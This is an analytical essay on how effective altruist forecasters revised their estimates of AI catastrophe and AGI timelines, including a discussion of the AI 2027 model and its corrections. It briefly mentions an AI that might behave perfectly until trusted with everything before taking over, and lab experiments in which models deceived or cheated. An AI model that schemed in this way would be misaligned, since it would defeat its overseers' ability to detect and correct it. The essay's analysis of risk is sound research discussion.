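In the summer of 2022, a few months before his review of Carlsmith's report came out, the forecaster Eli Lifland explained on the Effective Altruism Forum why he had been slow to accept high estimates of the danger from AI. He thought some of his reasons had no bearing on whether AI was dangerous. He enjoyed arguing against the consensus and found it boring to agree with the movement's career advisers. He wanted children, and found it hard to accept that AI might be the most likely reason for them to die young. He also liked being proved right, and predicting human extinction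 could only embarrass him, since nobody would survive to see that he had been correct.

He considered other reasons for doubt more legitimate. Many thoughtful people disagreed, technological forecasts have a poor record, and predictions of imminent doom or paradise resemble the stories some religions tell. He pointed readers to interviews with AI researchers and to an article on why some effective altruists were skeptical, and said he wanted more such work. But he concluded that these doubts justified further research, not treating AI as a lesser problem.

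He told commenters that he no longer hesitated to adopt views at least as worrying as a 15% chance of existential catastrophe this century. He guessed that his own estimate for 2100 would end up between 20% and 60%, and said the range was wide mostly because he was still working out what he thought. A jump in AI scores on competition mathematics had shortened his timelines, and he expected this to raise his estimate a bit.

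In his review, he gave Carlsmith's scenario a 30% chance of happening by 2070 and put the chance of any AI catastrophe at 35% to 40%. Both figures fall within the range he had given that summer. He never put a number on his earlier, more hesitant view, so the size of the change is unknown. His 30% was higher than Carlsmith's original 5% because he thought APS systems were much more dangerous, not because he expected them sooner. Both gave such systems a 65% chance of being feasible by 2070.

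Lifland doesn't seem to have published a new probability of catastrophe since then, but he helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with two endings. In the ending its writers thought more likely, AI systems kill nearly everyone. In the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), he said the writers had tried for a while to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but had trouble finding a realistic one. Carlsmith had a similar experience when he wrote out the best plan he could find for making superintelligence safe.

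Lifland's recent estimates are about timing. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, where he works with Kokotajlo, reported that both men now expected an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers sooner than they had before. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Their reasons included new measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, so news about capabilities clearly changed their forecasts. The change in timing doesn't show whether either of them now thinks such an AI would be more dangerous.

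### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner started out far more skeptical. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner 2021), his review of Carlsmith's report, he gave a 0.5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, or about 1.3% using Carlsmith's timelines. He accepted Carlsmith's estimates for incentives, alignment and a trillion-dollar failure. He thought competition would hold misaligned systems back, noting that others keep China and Amazon in check even though both are powerful and have their own aims.

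Carlsmith replied that competition among the powerful doesn't necessarily protect the weak, since humans compete with one another and chimpanzees are still at their mercy. Aschenbrenner said that research into the chances of a sudden leap in capabilities, or of long-running coordinated deception, could substantially change his estimate.

By March 2023 his figure was ten times as high. In *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, he wrote that he might put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI in the next 20 years at about 5%. Some of the increase may come from the wider definition, since this figure covers every kind of AI catastrophe and his 0.5% covered only Carlsmith's scenario. But the new deadline was 27 years earlier, which should have lowered the number, so he had very probably become more worried.

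Aschenbrenner describes one change of mind directly in the essay. He had assumed from a distance that plenty of well-funded people were working on AI safety, but then found perhaps 300 alignment researchers, compared with 100,000 people working on machine learning. About seven people at OpenAI were working on what he considered the central problem, how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. He doesn't say this is why his estimate rose, though it would be a natural reason.

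A footnote suggests another possible reason. Citing an analysis by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, Aschenbrenner now thought it quite plausible that, once AI could automate AI research, it would go from human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. That is close to the sudden leap that he had said in 2021 would undermine his optimism. If this did change his estimate, he was persuaded by an argument from the worried side. He still called himself optimistic. He considered alignment a solvable problem and expected society to wake up to it abruptly, as it had to covid in early 2020.

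Aschenbrenner published his 165-page *Situational Awareness* online in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Its best-known claim is that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" (abstract, Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024), which he reached by extending the trends that led from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Three years earlier, he had given only a 25% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. He seems to have published no new risk estimate since the essay, so it isn't clear whether he still puts the risk at 5%.

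Aschenbrenner has since started an investment fund that bets on AI, which some forum members took as a sign that he wasn't very worried. Another member, who was far more pessimistic than Aschenbrenner, disagreed, arguing that someone who expects a dangerous transition might reasonably want to be rich when it comes.

### Two writers on the forum

Most people who publish estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum have no special standing in AI, but some explain their estimates more fully than the movement's leaders do. In June 2025, Liam Robins (2025) published *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* after a live debate with Liron Shapira, who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 50%. Robins later gave this estimate as 3.38%. A little over a year after the post, he had raised it to 17.42%.

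Shapira had listed eleven claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", and argued that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them. Robins gave each claim a probability and combined them. By the figures he later reported, the result in 2025 was 37.5%. He thought this was far too high because superforecasters gave much lower estimates, so many earlier prophecies of doom had failed, and AI companies and governments didn't seem alarmed. He cut it by more than a factor of ten.

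In 2026 his eleven claims gave 42.2%, only slightly more than before, but he had decided that most of the cuts were a mistake. Earlier prophets of doom had mostly been cranks or zealots, whereas the people warning about AI included leading scientists. Company insiders had also begun to sound alarmed. He still deferred to the superforecasters, but gave them 60% of the weight, down from 80%. Their median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, so his new estimate was

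0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% ≈ 17.42%.

If Robins had put the previous year's 37.5% into this formula, the result would have been about 15.5%. So changing his mind about the eleven claims added only about two of the fourteen percentage points to his estimate, and changing how much he trusted his own reasoning added the other twelve. That second change was still partly a response to news, since one reason he trusted superforecasters less was that they had badly underestimated AI progress. The formula also combines estimates of different events, because the superforecasters' figure is for the death of at least 10% of people, and Robins was estimating doom.

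Some of Robins's changes on particular claims are more informative than his overall estimate. In 2025, he wrote that his estimate that AI would be aligned by default had fallen from about 60% to 40% because of experiments by Anthropic and OpenAI in which models behaved deceptively or cheated. In 2026, his estimate that people would notice and stop a dangerous AI rose from 20% to 30%, because a series of AI accidents had drawn attention without causing catastrophe. Garfinkel, and later Barnett and colleagues, had argued that gradual progress would give people time to correct mistakes. Robins moved toward their view on this point, but in response to events rather than their arguments.

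In a short 2025 post about shifting "vibes", another forum writer reported lowering their estimate from about 5% to about 1% over a couple of years. Both numbers come from that post, so the 5% is a recollection. The writer called the change a feeling, said the post had taken about half an hour to write, and still thought AI was probably a very serious issue.

Several of the reasons were political or commercial. AI revenue was now spread across many companies, so it seemed less likely that one of them would escape government control. The public was coming to dislike the technology, and the writer thought that expected dates for AGI were moving later, which would give regulators more time. One reason was closer to the skeptics' arguments: people have often expected the end of the world and have nearly always reasoned badly about it.

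But the post also listed reasons to worry more, such as tension between the United States and China, and it didn't say how much each reason mattered. One reader couldn't see how the list justified lowering the estimate from 5% to 1%. The point about timelines also looks weaker now, because by the following year Lifland and Kokotajlo expected powerful AI sooner.

### Karnofsky and MacAskill

Karnofsky's published statements suggest that his estimate of the risk rose a lot. In 2016 he wrote that a globally catastrophic AI accident didn't have a high overall likelihood. In August 2022, discussing a hypothetical in which someone was about to develop transformative AI, he said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. According to the written summary of an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he gave roughly even odds of things going well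 if humanity stays as reckless as it is.

His 2022 and 2025 statements were about the risk if transformative AI arrives, whereas his 2016 statement didn't assume that it would. In 2016 he gave at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years. If he had also thought then that its arrival would carry a 50% risk, the overall risk over those 20 years could still have been as low as 5%, which he could fairly have called "not high". His 2025 estimate of even odds is in the middle of the range he had allowed in 2022. His published numbers therefore don't show that he became more worried between 2016 and 2025, though he may well have.

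Things can also go badly without an AI takeover. In 2023, Paul Christiano gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of a takeover. Karnofsky's odds of "things going well" may account for a similarly wide range of failures.

In 2025 he gave reasons for both a higher and a lower estimate. When asked to rate humanity's handling of AI from 0 to 10, he said probably close to 0. He told Wiblin that an AI planning to take over might do best to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of everything, in which case nobody would ever see convincing evidence of danger. But he thought the earliest human-level systems might be only somewhat misaligned, and that with fairly simple precautions, a few months of their work could amount to millions of person-years of research, much of it on safety.

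By then he had joined Anthropic. His wife is its president and a co-founder, which gives him a large financial stake in the company. According to the interview's summary, this stake meant people could not see him as independent no matter where he worked. An employee might be tempted to understate the danger of the company's product, but Karnofsky still estimated even odds of failure.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% to 10% in a March 2025 podcast. That autumn, responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he described the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, and gave 1% to 40% as an example. The higher upper figure doesn't necessarily mean he had become more pessimistic, since an unchanged estimate of 7%, for example, would fit both ranges. He gave the second range while explaining which estimates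 would support his preferred strategy of trying many different precautions at once, so he may have meant to include people more worried than himself.

### Shah and Cotra

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, published one of the smallest and most easily interpreted revisions. An early issue of his Alignment Newsletter listed him as one of four researchers who were optimistic that AI safety would be solved "by default". They weren't convinced by the traditional arguments, and thought sudden leaps in capability fairly unlikely. Shah later assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers, and got a 3% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He then wrote in the Alignment Newsletter (2021) that his probability for the fourth premise had probably been too low, and that he would now say something more like 4%.

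The fourth premise is that misaligned systems do more than $1 trillion of damage. Raising its probability by a third, for instance from 45% to 60%, would be enough to raise the overall estimate from 3% to 4%. Shah estimated the same event by the same date both times and said which step he had changed, which few others in this history have done. He also called the difference between his number and Carlsmith's tiny compared with how uncertain they both were, and his own revision was tiny by the same standard.

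Ajeya Cotra's best-known revision concerns only when transformative AI will arrive. In 2020, while at Open Philanthropy, she estimated a 50% chance that it would arrive by about 2050. In August 2022 she moved that date to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world. She doesn't seem to have published two comparable estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

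### Have the critics changed their minds?

None of the best-known internal critics seems to have published a revised probability since 2023, and Grace's list of counterarguments didn't include a probability to revise. In his June 2026 paper, Thorstad discusses what his rejection of the power-seeking argument implies for longtermism and AI governance, but he doesn't update the estimate in his review.

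The critics saw the same AI progress as everyone else, but it should have affected their estimates very differently. The table shows what each critic's overall estimate would be if they now thought the kind of AI in question was 95% likely to be feasible by 2070 and changed nothing else. It assumes that Sempere's 10% was an unconditional estimate for 2070.

| | Chance that such AI is feasible by 2070, when last stated | Overall estimate, when last stated | Overall estimate if feasibility rose to 95% |
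|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere | 40% | 10% | 24% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.000025% |

Sempere's estimate would rise above the Future Fund's conditional 15% even if he kept all his criticisms. Garfinkel's would triple but still be low. Thorstad's would hardly change, because almost all of his optimism comes from the later premises.

### Reasons given, and people who say nothing

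Five of these people described a change in their own view of the danger, or published numbers that clearly imply one.

| | Earlier | Later | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | Hesitant, no number | 35–40% by 2070 (2022) | Reflection, and to a lesser extent AI progress |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% by 2070 (2021) | 5% within 20 years (2023) | None stated, but he had seen how little alignment work there was |
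| Shah | 3% by 2070 | 4% by 2070 (both 2021) | Rethinking one premise |
| Robins | 3.38% (2025) | 17.42% (2026) | Less deference to outsiders, and some new evidence |
| Forum writer | 5% (as recalled in 2025) | 1% (2025) | Politics, business and later expected dates for AGI |

None of the five named an internal critique as the reason for the change. Skeptical forecasters had some influence on Robins, whose estimate would be 42% without them.

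People who publish a change of mind are not a random sample of effective altruists, though. Someone whose estimate was 10% in 2020 and is still 10% has little reason to write about it. Suppose that out of a hundred people, thirty raise their estimates, thirty lower them by the same amount and forty don't change. If a third of those who raised their estimates write a post about it, but only a tenth of those who lowered them do, readers will see ten increases and three decreases. They might conclude that the community is growing more alarmed, even though its average estimate hasn't changed.

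There are reasons to suspect such a bias. People who decide that AI isn't very dangerous may move to another cause and stop writing about AI, as Sempere argued about skeptics in general. If they become more worried, they may start working on the problem, and then journalists and podcast hosts will ask for their estimates. Interest in such estimates grew in September 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls an online panic.

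The bias could also favor decreases. In a community where most people are worried, a fall from 5% to 1% is more surprising than a rise from 5% to 10%, so it may attract more readers. People who share Lifland's worry about embarrassment would also be less likely to announce high estimates. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger, so counting published increases and decreases is a poor way to tell whether most people's estimates rose or fell.

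One remedy is to publish on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed. The AI Futures Project tentatively plans to update its forecasts of AI progress every quarter. If more people did the same with their estimates of catastrophe, they would also leave a record of the times when a new critique or a new model didn't change their minds.

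## Critics, capability news or reflection: what explains the changes

An unconditional estimate is the product of two probabilities:

chance of an AI catastrophe by some date = chance of advanced AI by that date × chance of catastrophe if it arrives.

The chance of an AI catastrophe by a given date can be estimated by multiplying the chance that advanced AI arrives by then by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does, though this leaves out catastrophes caused by less advanced AI. News of faster progress directly raises the first probability, while most critiques from within effective altruism concern the second. When someone publishes only the combined estimate, readers can't see which probability changed, but they can sometimes work out how much of the change timelines could explain.

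### What timelines alone could do

Carlsmith is the best person to try this on, because he published all the parts. His six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, and one of them was a 65% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. Suppose AI progress had made him certain that they would be, and he had changed nothing else. His estimate would have become

0.0514 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.079,

or 7.9%. If he had also become certain that companies would have strong incentives to build such systems, he would have reached 9.9%, still just short of 10%. But by May 2022 his estimate was above 10%, so he must have come to think that APS systems were more dangerous. This fits the reason he later gave, which was about how frightened he would be if he actually faced them.

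News about timelines could have changed estimates much more among people who thought advanced AI was unlikely. Beckstead's figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 15% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived, so such news could have raised his unconditional estimate from 6% to as much as 15%. David Wallace's could have risen from 2% to 20%. Either of them could have agreed with every critic about the danger of AGI, lowered his conditional estimate a little, and still ended up with a much higher unconditional estimate.

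Capability news can also change the conditional estimate, for instance by suggesting that there is less time to make AI safe. Carlsmith pointed out in his report that timelines also affect how much we can learn from present systems. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, it will probably resemble today's models, so tests of those models are better evidence about it.

People can find it hard to tell which part of their own estimate has changed. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". They put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, or 18% overall. GPT-6 then comes out and is as smart as they expected, but their estimate rises to 50%. The release justified a rise of only two points, from 18% to 20%. The other 30 points come from a change of mind about how dangerous such a model is, although the person would probably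 say that GPT-6 had changed their estimate.

### The estimates beside the news

If capability news explains the changes, estimates should move at about the time the news arrives. Kokotajlo and Lifland have unusually long records of predicting when AGI will arrive, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table shows their median dates, mostly from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last column gives other people's estimates of the danger.

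| Period | AI news | Kokotajlo's date for AGI | Lifland's date for AGI | Estimates of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | Scaling laws, GPT-3 | 2050, then 2029 | 2060 | Ord 10%, Carlsmith 5% |
| January to July 2022 | High scores in mathematics and on exam questions | 2029 | 2050 | Carlsmith above 10% |
| Late 2022 to early 2024 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | 2027 | 2038 | Aschenbrenner 5%, up from 0.5%; Ord reports no clear direction |
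| 2025 | GPT-5, early coding agents | 2028, then 2030 | 2031, then 2035 | Carlsmith "double-digit" |
| 2026 | Much better coding agents | about 2029 | about 2033 | Robins 17%, up from 3% |

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive follow capability news fairly well. Kokotajlo's median moved twenty years earlier during 2020, when researchers showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and OpenAI released GPT-3. His reason isn't on record, but Lifland said he moved his estimate from 2060 to 2050 because he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks.

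News can also make people expect AGI later. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he now thought full automation of AI research within three years was about half as likely as before. Kokotajlo recommended Greenblatt's reasoning and moved his own median to the end of 2029. Then coding agents improved faster than he or Lifland had expected, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both men's dates for AGI about a year and a half earlier. It noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

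Estimates of catastrophe follow the news much less closely. Carlsmith's estimate doubled before ChatGPT came out, and Ord reported no overall change after both ChatGPT and GPT-4. Carlsmith called the risk "double-digit" in November 2025, when Kokotajlo and Lifland were moving their dates later. Aschenbrenner published his 5% estimate in the month GPT-4 came out, so the timing fits, but he wrote about how few people worked on alignment and how quickly AI might improve itself. Robins's estimate also rose during a period of fast progress, but most of the rise came from trusting his own reasoning more and the superforecasters less.

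Even a change in one person's timelines can result from both arguments and events. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 and said the main reason was an argument by Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic. He added that he probably found the argument convincing because events, such as a slowdown in the gains from making models larger, had shaped his intuitions.

People can also agree about the news and disagree about what it means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters had expected more progress that year than happened, but concluded that they had little reason as a group to change their minds. It noted that someone can expect AI to do well on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to take a long time, because they don't think the benchmarks measure the right thing. Much of the disagreement between Lifland and Mechanize,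 the company that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run, is about whether benchmarks measure the right thing. A new record score might therefore shorten Lifland's timelines without changing theirs.

### When growing worry is reasonable

In the 2023 essay that includes the GPT-6 example, Carlsmith wrote that he and others tended to become much more worried when a new model came out, even when it was about as good as they had expected. He thought this was usually a mistake, because people who can foresee that they will be more worried should be more worried already.

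His argument starts from the rule that a person's probability estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. They can still predict which way their estimate will move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election expects tomorrow's newspaper to raise that to 100%, but the 1% chance of a fall to zero balances the 99% chance of a small rise.

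The rule limits how often an estimate can double. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and thinks there is a 60% chance that they will one day put it at 10% or more. The average of their future estimates is at least 6% (0.60 × 10%), so their current estimate should also be at least 6%. To be consistent, they can give at most a 50% chance to their estimate ever doubling, and at most a 10% chance to it growing tenfold.

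This rule is demanding for people with very low estimates. Thorstad's estimate in his review of Carlsmith's report was 0.00002%. To be consistent, he could put the chance of ever seeing evidence that raised it to 0.2% at no more than 1 in 10,000. According to Carlsmith, by 2023 Thorstad had come to think his estimate was too high, and wasn't convinced that estimating AI risk made good methodological sense. The rule is just as demanding for someone 99.99% sure of doom, who should put the chance of their estimate ever falling to 99% below 1%.

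The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave about a 1% chance to the test result that they said would raise their estimate of AI catastrophe tenfold. Those forecasts are consistent, because a result that would raise an estimate tenfold can have at most a 10% chance of occurring.

Carlsmith thought people who consider a catastrophe unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over time, since evidence tends to favor whatever is true. If they keep becoming more worried, something may be wrong with their estimate. But he described an exception, which he got from Katja Grace.

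A person is in a boat on a river. They think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign a mile downstream will say so. If there is a waterfall, they think there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill them. Their chance of dying is

0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08,

or 8%. They also think it 80% likely that they will pass the one-mile mark without seeing a sign, and then the chance will be 10%. So they expect to become more worried about something that they think probably won't happen. There is no inconsistency, because if the sign does appear their estimate will drop to zero, and the average is still 8% (0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 0%).

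Someone who thinks AGI is likely and carries a small risk is in a similar position. Each year without a long stall in AI progress is like another stretch of river without a sign, and should raise their estimate slightly until AGI arrives and proves safe or not. But the estimate should rise no higher than their conditional estimate, which is the risk they assign if AGI is built. The equivalent figure in the river example is 10%, and Carlsmith's in 2021 was 7.9%. His overall estimate might reasonably have risen by half over several decades as APS systems came to look certain, but it more than doubled in thirteen months.

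The exception also requires that the person can't learn the waterfall's size before they pass the place for the sign. If a big waterfall can be heard for miles, a quiet river should reassure them. Pope, Belrose and Barnett all think today's models already provide evidence about how controllable later ones will be. If they are right, people who think the danger is small should expect some reassurance before AGI arrives, which would offset some or all of the upward creep.

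Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone say in 2018 that they would accept experimental evidence as a reason for concern about AI, but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. He objected that evidence doesn't work this way. If a frightening result would raise an estimate of the risk, then running the experiment and not getting that result has to lower the estimate at least slightly.

Carlsmith didn't think people should apply the rule too strictly. His own worry went up and down from day to day, and Grace suggested to him that people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at once, so the number they give depends on which part they are thinking about. One reader of the essay objected that nobody really has a probability for every opinion they might hold in the future. That seems right, so a single doubled estimate doesn't prove anyone made a mistake. Even an ideally consistent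 person's estimate could double up to half the time.

The essay is most useful for separating the effects of news from those of reflection. Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly, but trying the newest ones made him feel that the danger was real. In April 2023 he read a paper about 25 AI characters living in a simulated town and felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself, even though a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that he would someday read about something similar. In both cases he had already expected the development, and seeing it happen made him take it seriously. Someone in that position may honestly report that a new model changed their mind, even though an hour of careful thought a year earlier might have done the same.

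### A critique that did change a forecast

One forum writer's critique had a measurable effect on timelines, though not on an estimate of catastrophe. In April 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, which included a computer model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any programming task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. In June, titotal, the blogger who later wrote about the optimizer's curse, published a long critique of the model's assumptions and code.

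One version of the model extended a trend that METR had measured in AI "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can usually complete, measured by how long they take a person. In nearly half of its runs, the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes four and a half, and so on, and all the doublings together, however many there are, take

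5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in a little over four years. As titotal pointed out, this happens on the same date whether AI starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), the model's makers said that anyone who starts the curve from a shorter time horizon should also make the first doubling slower, which would delay the point at which the curve reaches infinity. They also defended the accelerating curve itself, because an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a steady exponential trend never reaches. They now thought they should have given the accelerating curve more weight.

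But titotal had also found a mistake that they acknowledged. In the model, AI was already making research 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The code filled in the values between these two incorrectly, giving about 3.1 at the halfway point when Lifland had intended about 1.9. When titotal ran the model backward, it implied that AI had slowed researchers down a few years earlier, which made no sense.

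Fixing that mistake delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. Lifland and his colleagues also made changes in response to another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few small ones of their own. They paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. All the changes together moved the median in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

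Between April and July 2025, Lifland also moved his own median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033. He attributed the change partly to the corrections and partly to "downlift", which presumably refers to evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. This is one of the clearest explanations anyone has given for a changed forecast, because he credited both critics and news at the time.

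At the end of 2025 they replaced the model. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project compared the new version with the old one, using Lifland's central value for every input and the accelerating curve. The new model put the superhuman coder about five years later, for these reasons:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the time-horizon trend and other inputs | about 1 year later |
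| AI speeds up research less before it reaches superhuman coding | about 2 years later |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | about 1 year later |

The mistake titotal found explains only part of the two years in the second row. News about AI capabilities explains even less, about 0.6 of the five years, which came from measured time horizons growing more slowly than the old model predicted. Most of the change came from the model's makers rethinking how AI research works. For example, they had assumed without realizing it that further software improvements would not become harder to find.

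Several newspapers then reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of humanity. They compared 2027, the year he had once thought most likely, with a newer median, which is a different statistic. His median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. He reversed more than half of that shift in April 2026, when he and Lifland saw how fast coding agents were improving.

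In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become slightly shorter again, and that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*. By then they relied less on time horizons and gave the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers' work. One reason was that the forecast depended enormously on whether the time-horizon trend would accelerate, and people disagreed strongly about whether it would. This closely resembles titotal's main complaint, although they didn't attribute the change to titotal.

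Anyone could measure the effect of this critique because it was about a computer program. The program's makers had offered to pay for corrections, and once they accepted that a line of code was wrong, they could fix it and see how far the date moved. The effect of Thorstad's objection that nobody has shown why AI systems would seek power can't be measured this way, because someone who accepts it still has to decide how much to lower their estimate.

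A later date for powerful AI also makes little difference to most estimates of catastrophe. Suppose someone relied entirely on this model, treated a superhuman coder as the dangerous kind of AI, and gave it a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. For AI built by the end of 2027, the corrections would have lowered their risk estimate from 11% to 6%. But a two-year delay would hardly change their estimate for AI built by 2070.

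### Ignored, already counted, or holding estimates down

Carlsmith clearly did not ignore the critics, though others may have, which could explain why the critics had little visible effect. His 2021 report lists several skeptics whose objections he tried to take into account, including Garfinkel, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He also questioned a standard argument on his own side, that people control the fate of chimpanzees because people are more intelligent. He noted that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

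Critics' influence is harder to rule out in other cases. Ord's 2024 talk covered several points that critics had raised, but he named none of them. Open Philanthropy's judges read skeptical essays and gave prizes to six, but they never published whether their own estimates changed.

Another possibility is that people had already allowed for the critics' arguments by the time the critics published them. Carlsmith's report is good evidence of this. In a footnote, he says that his basic picture might be misleading if human power comes more from shared knowledge than from individual intelligence, and he thanks Grace and Garfinkel for discussing this with him. He therefore had little reason to lower his estimate again when Grace published that argument in her 2022 list.

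Lifland did something similar with his timelines. In April 2025 the two versions of his model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030, partly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. In 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had allowed for them. A forecaster who does this can accept a correction to their model and hardly change their own forecast.

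Anyone can explain an unchanged estimate by saying that people had already allowed for the other side's arguments, but this explanation does make one prediction. If people have allowed for those arguments correctly, hearing them in full should raise their estimates about as much as it lowers them, because some arguments will turn out weaker than they expected and others stronger. In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group's median fell by five points, partly because of political news, so they may have allowed slightly too little for the skeptics' arguments.

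People can take an argument into account and later give it a different weight. Carlsmith's 5% estimate reflected both the skeptics' objections and his own lack of fear. Once he stopped treating his lack of fear as evidence, he could raise the estimate without a new rebuttal to Garfinkel or Grace.

The critics may also have kept estimates from rising further. Between 2020 and 2026 many people came to expect AGI much sooner, which should have raised their unconditional estimates if nothing else had changed. Where an estimate stayed flat, skeptical arguments might have offset the effect of shorter timelines. Ord is a possible example, since his 10% should now be about 18% unless he has become more hopeful about what happens once AI arrives. But the reasons for hope he gave in 2024 were language models and government action.

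AI researchers' median estimate of the danger didn't change between 2022 and 2023, although their timelines shortened, and most of them had never read the internal critiques. A conditional estimate can therefore stay the same through a year of startling news without critics' influence. And people who were already fairly sure that AGI would come by their deadline had little room to raise their unconditional estimates.

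The best evidence that skeptics held an estimate down comes from Robins, who would have published 42% in 2026 instead of 17% if he had ignored the superforecasters. Carlsmith also said that the superforecasters and similar evidence had made him somewhat more skeptical, though he gave no number. Both men were deferring to other people's estimates, and neither said that a particular skeptical argument had kept his own estimate down.
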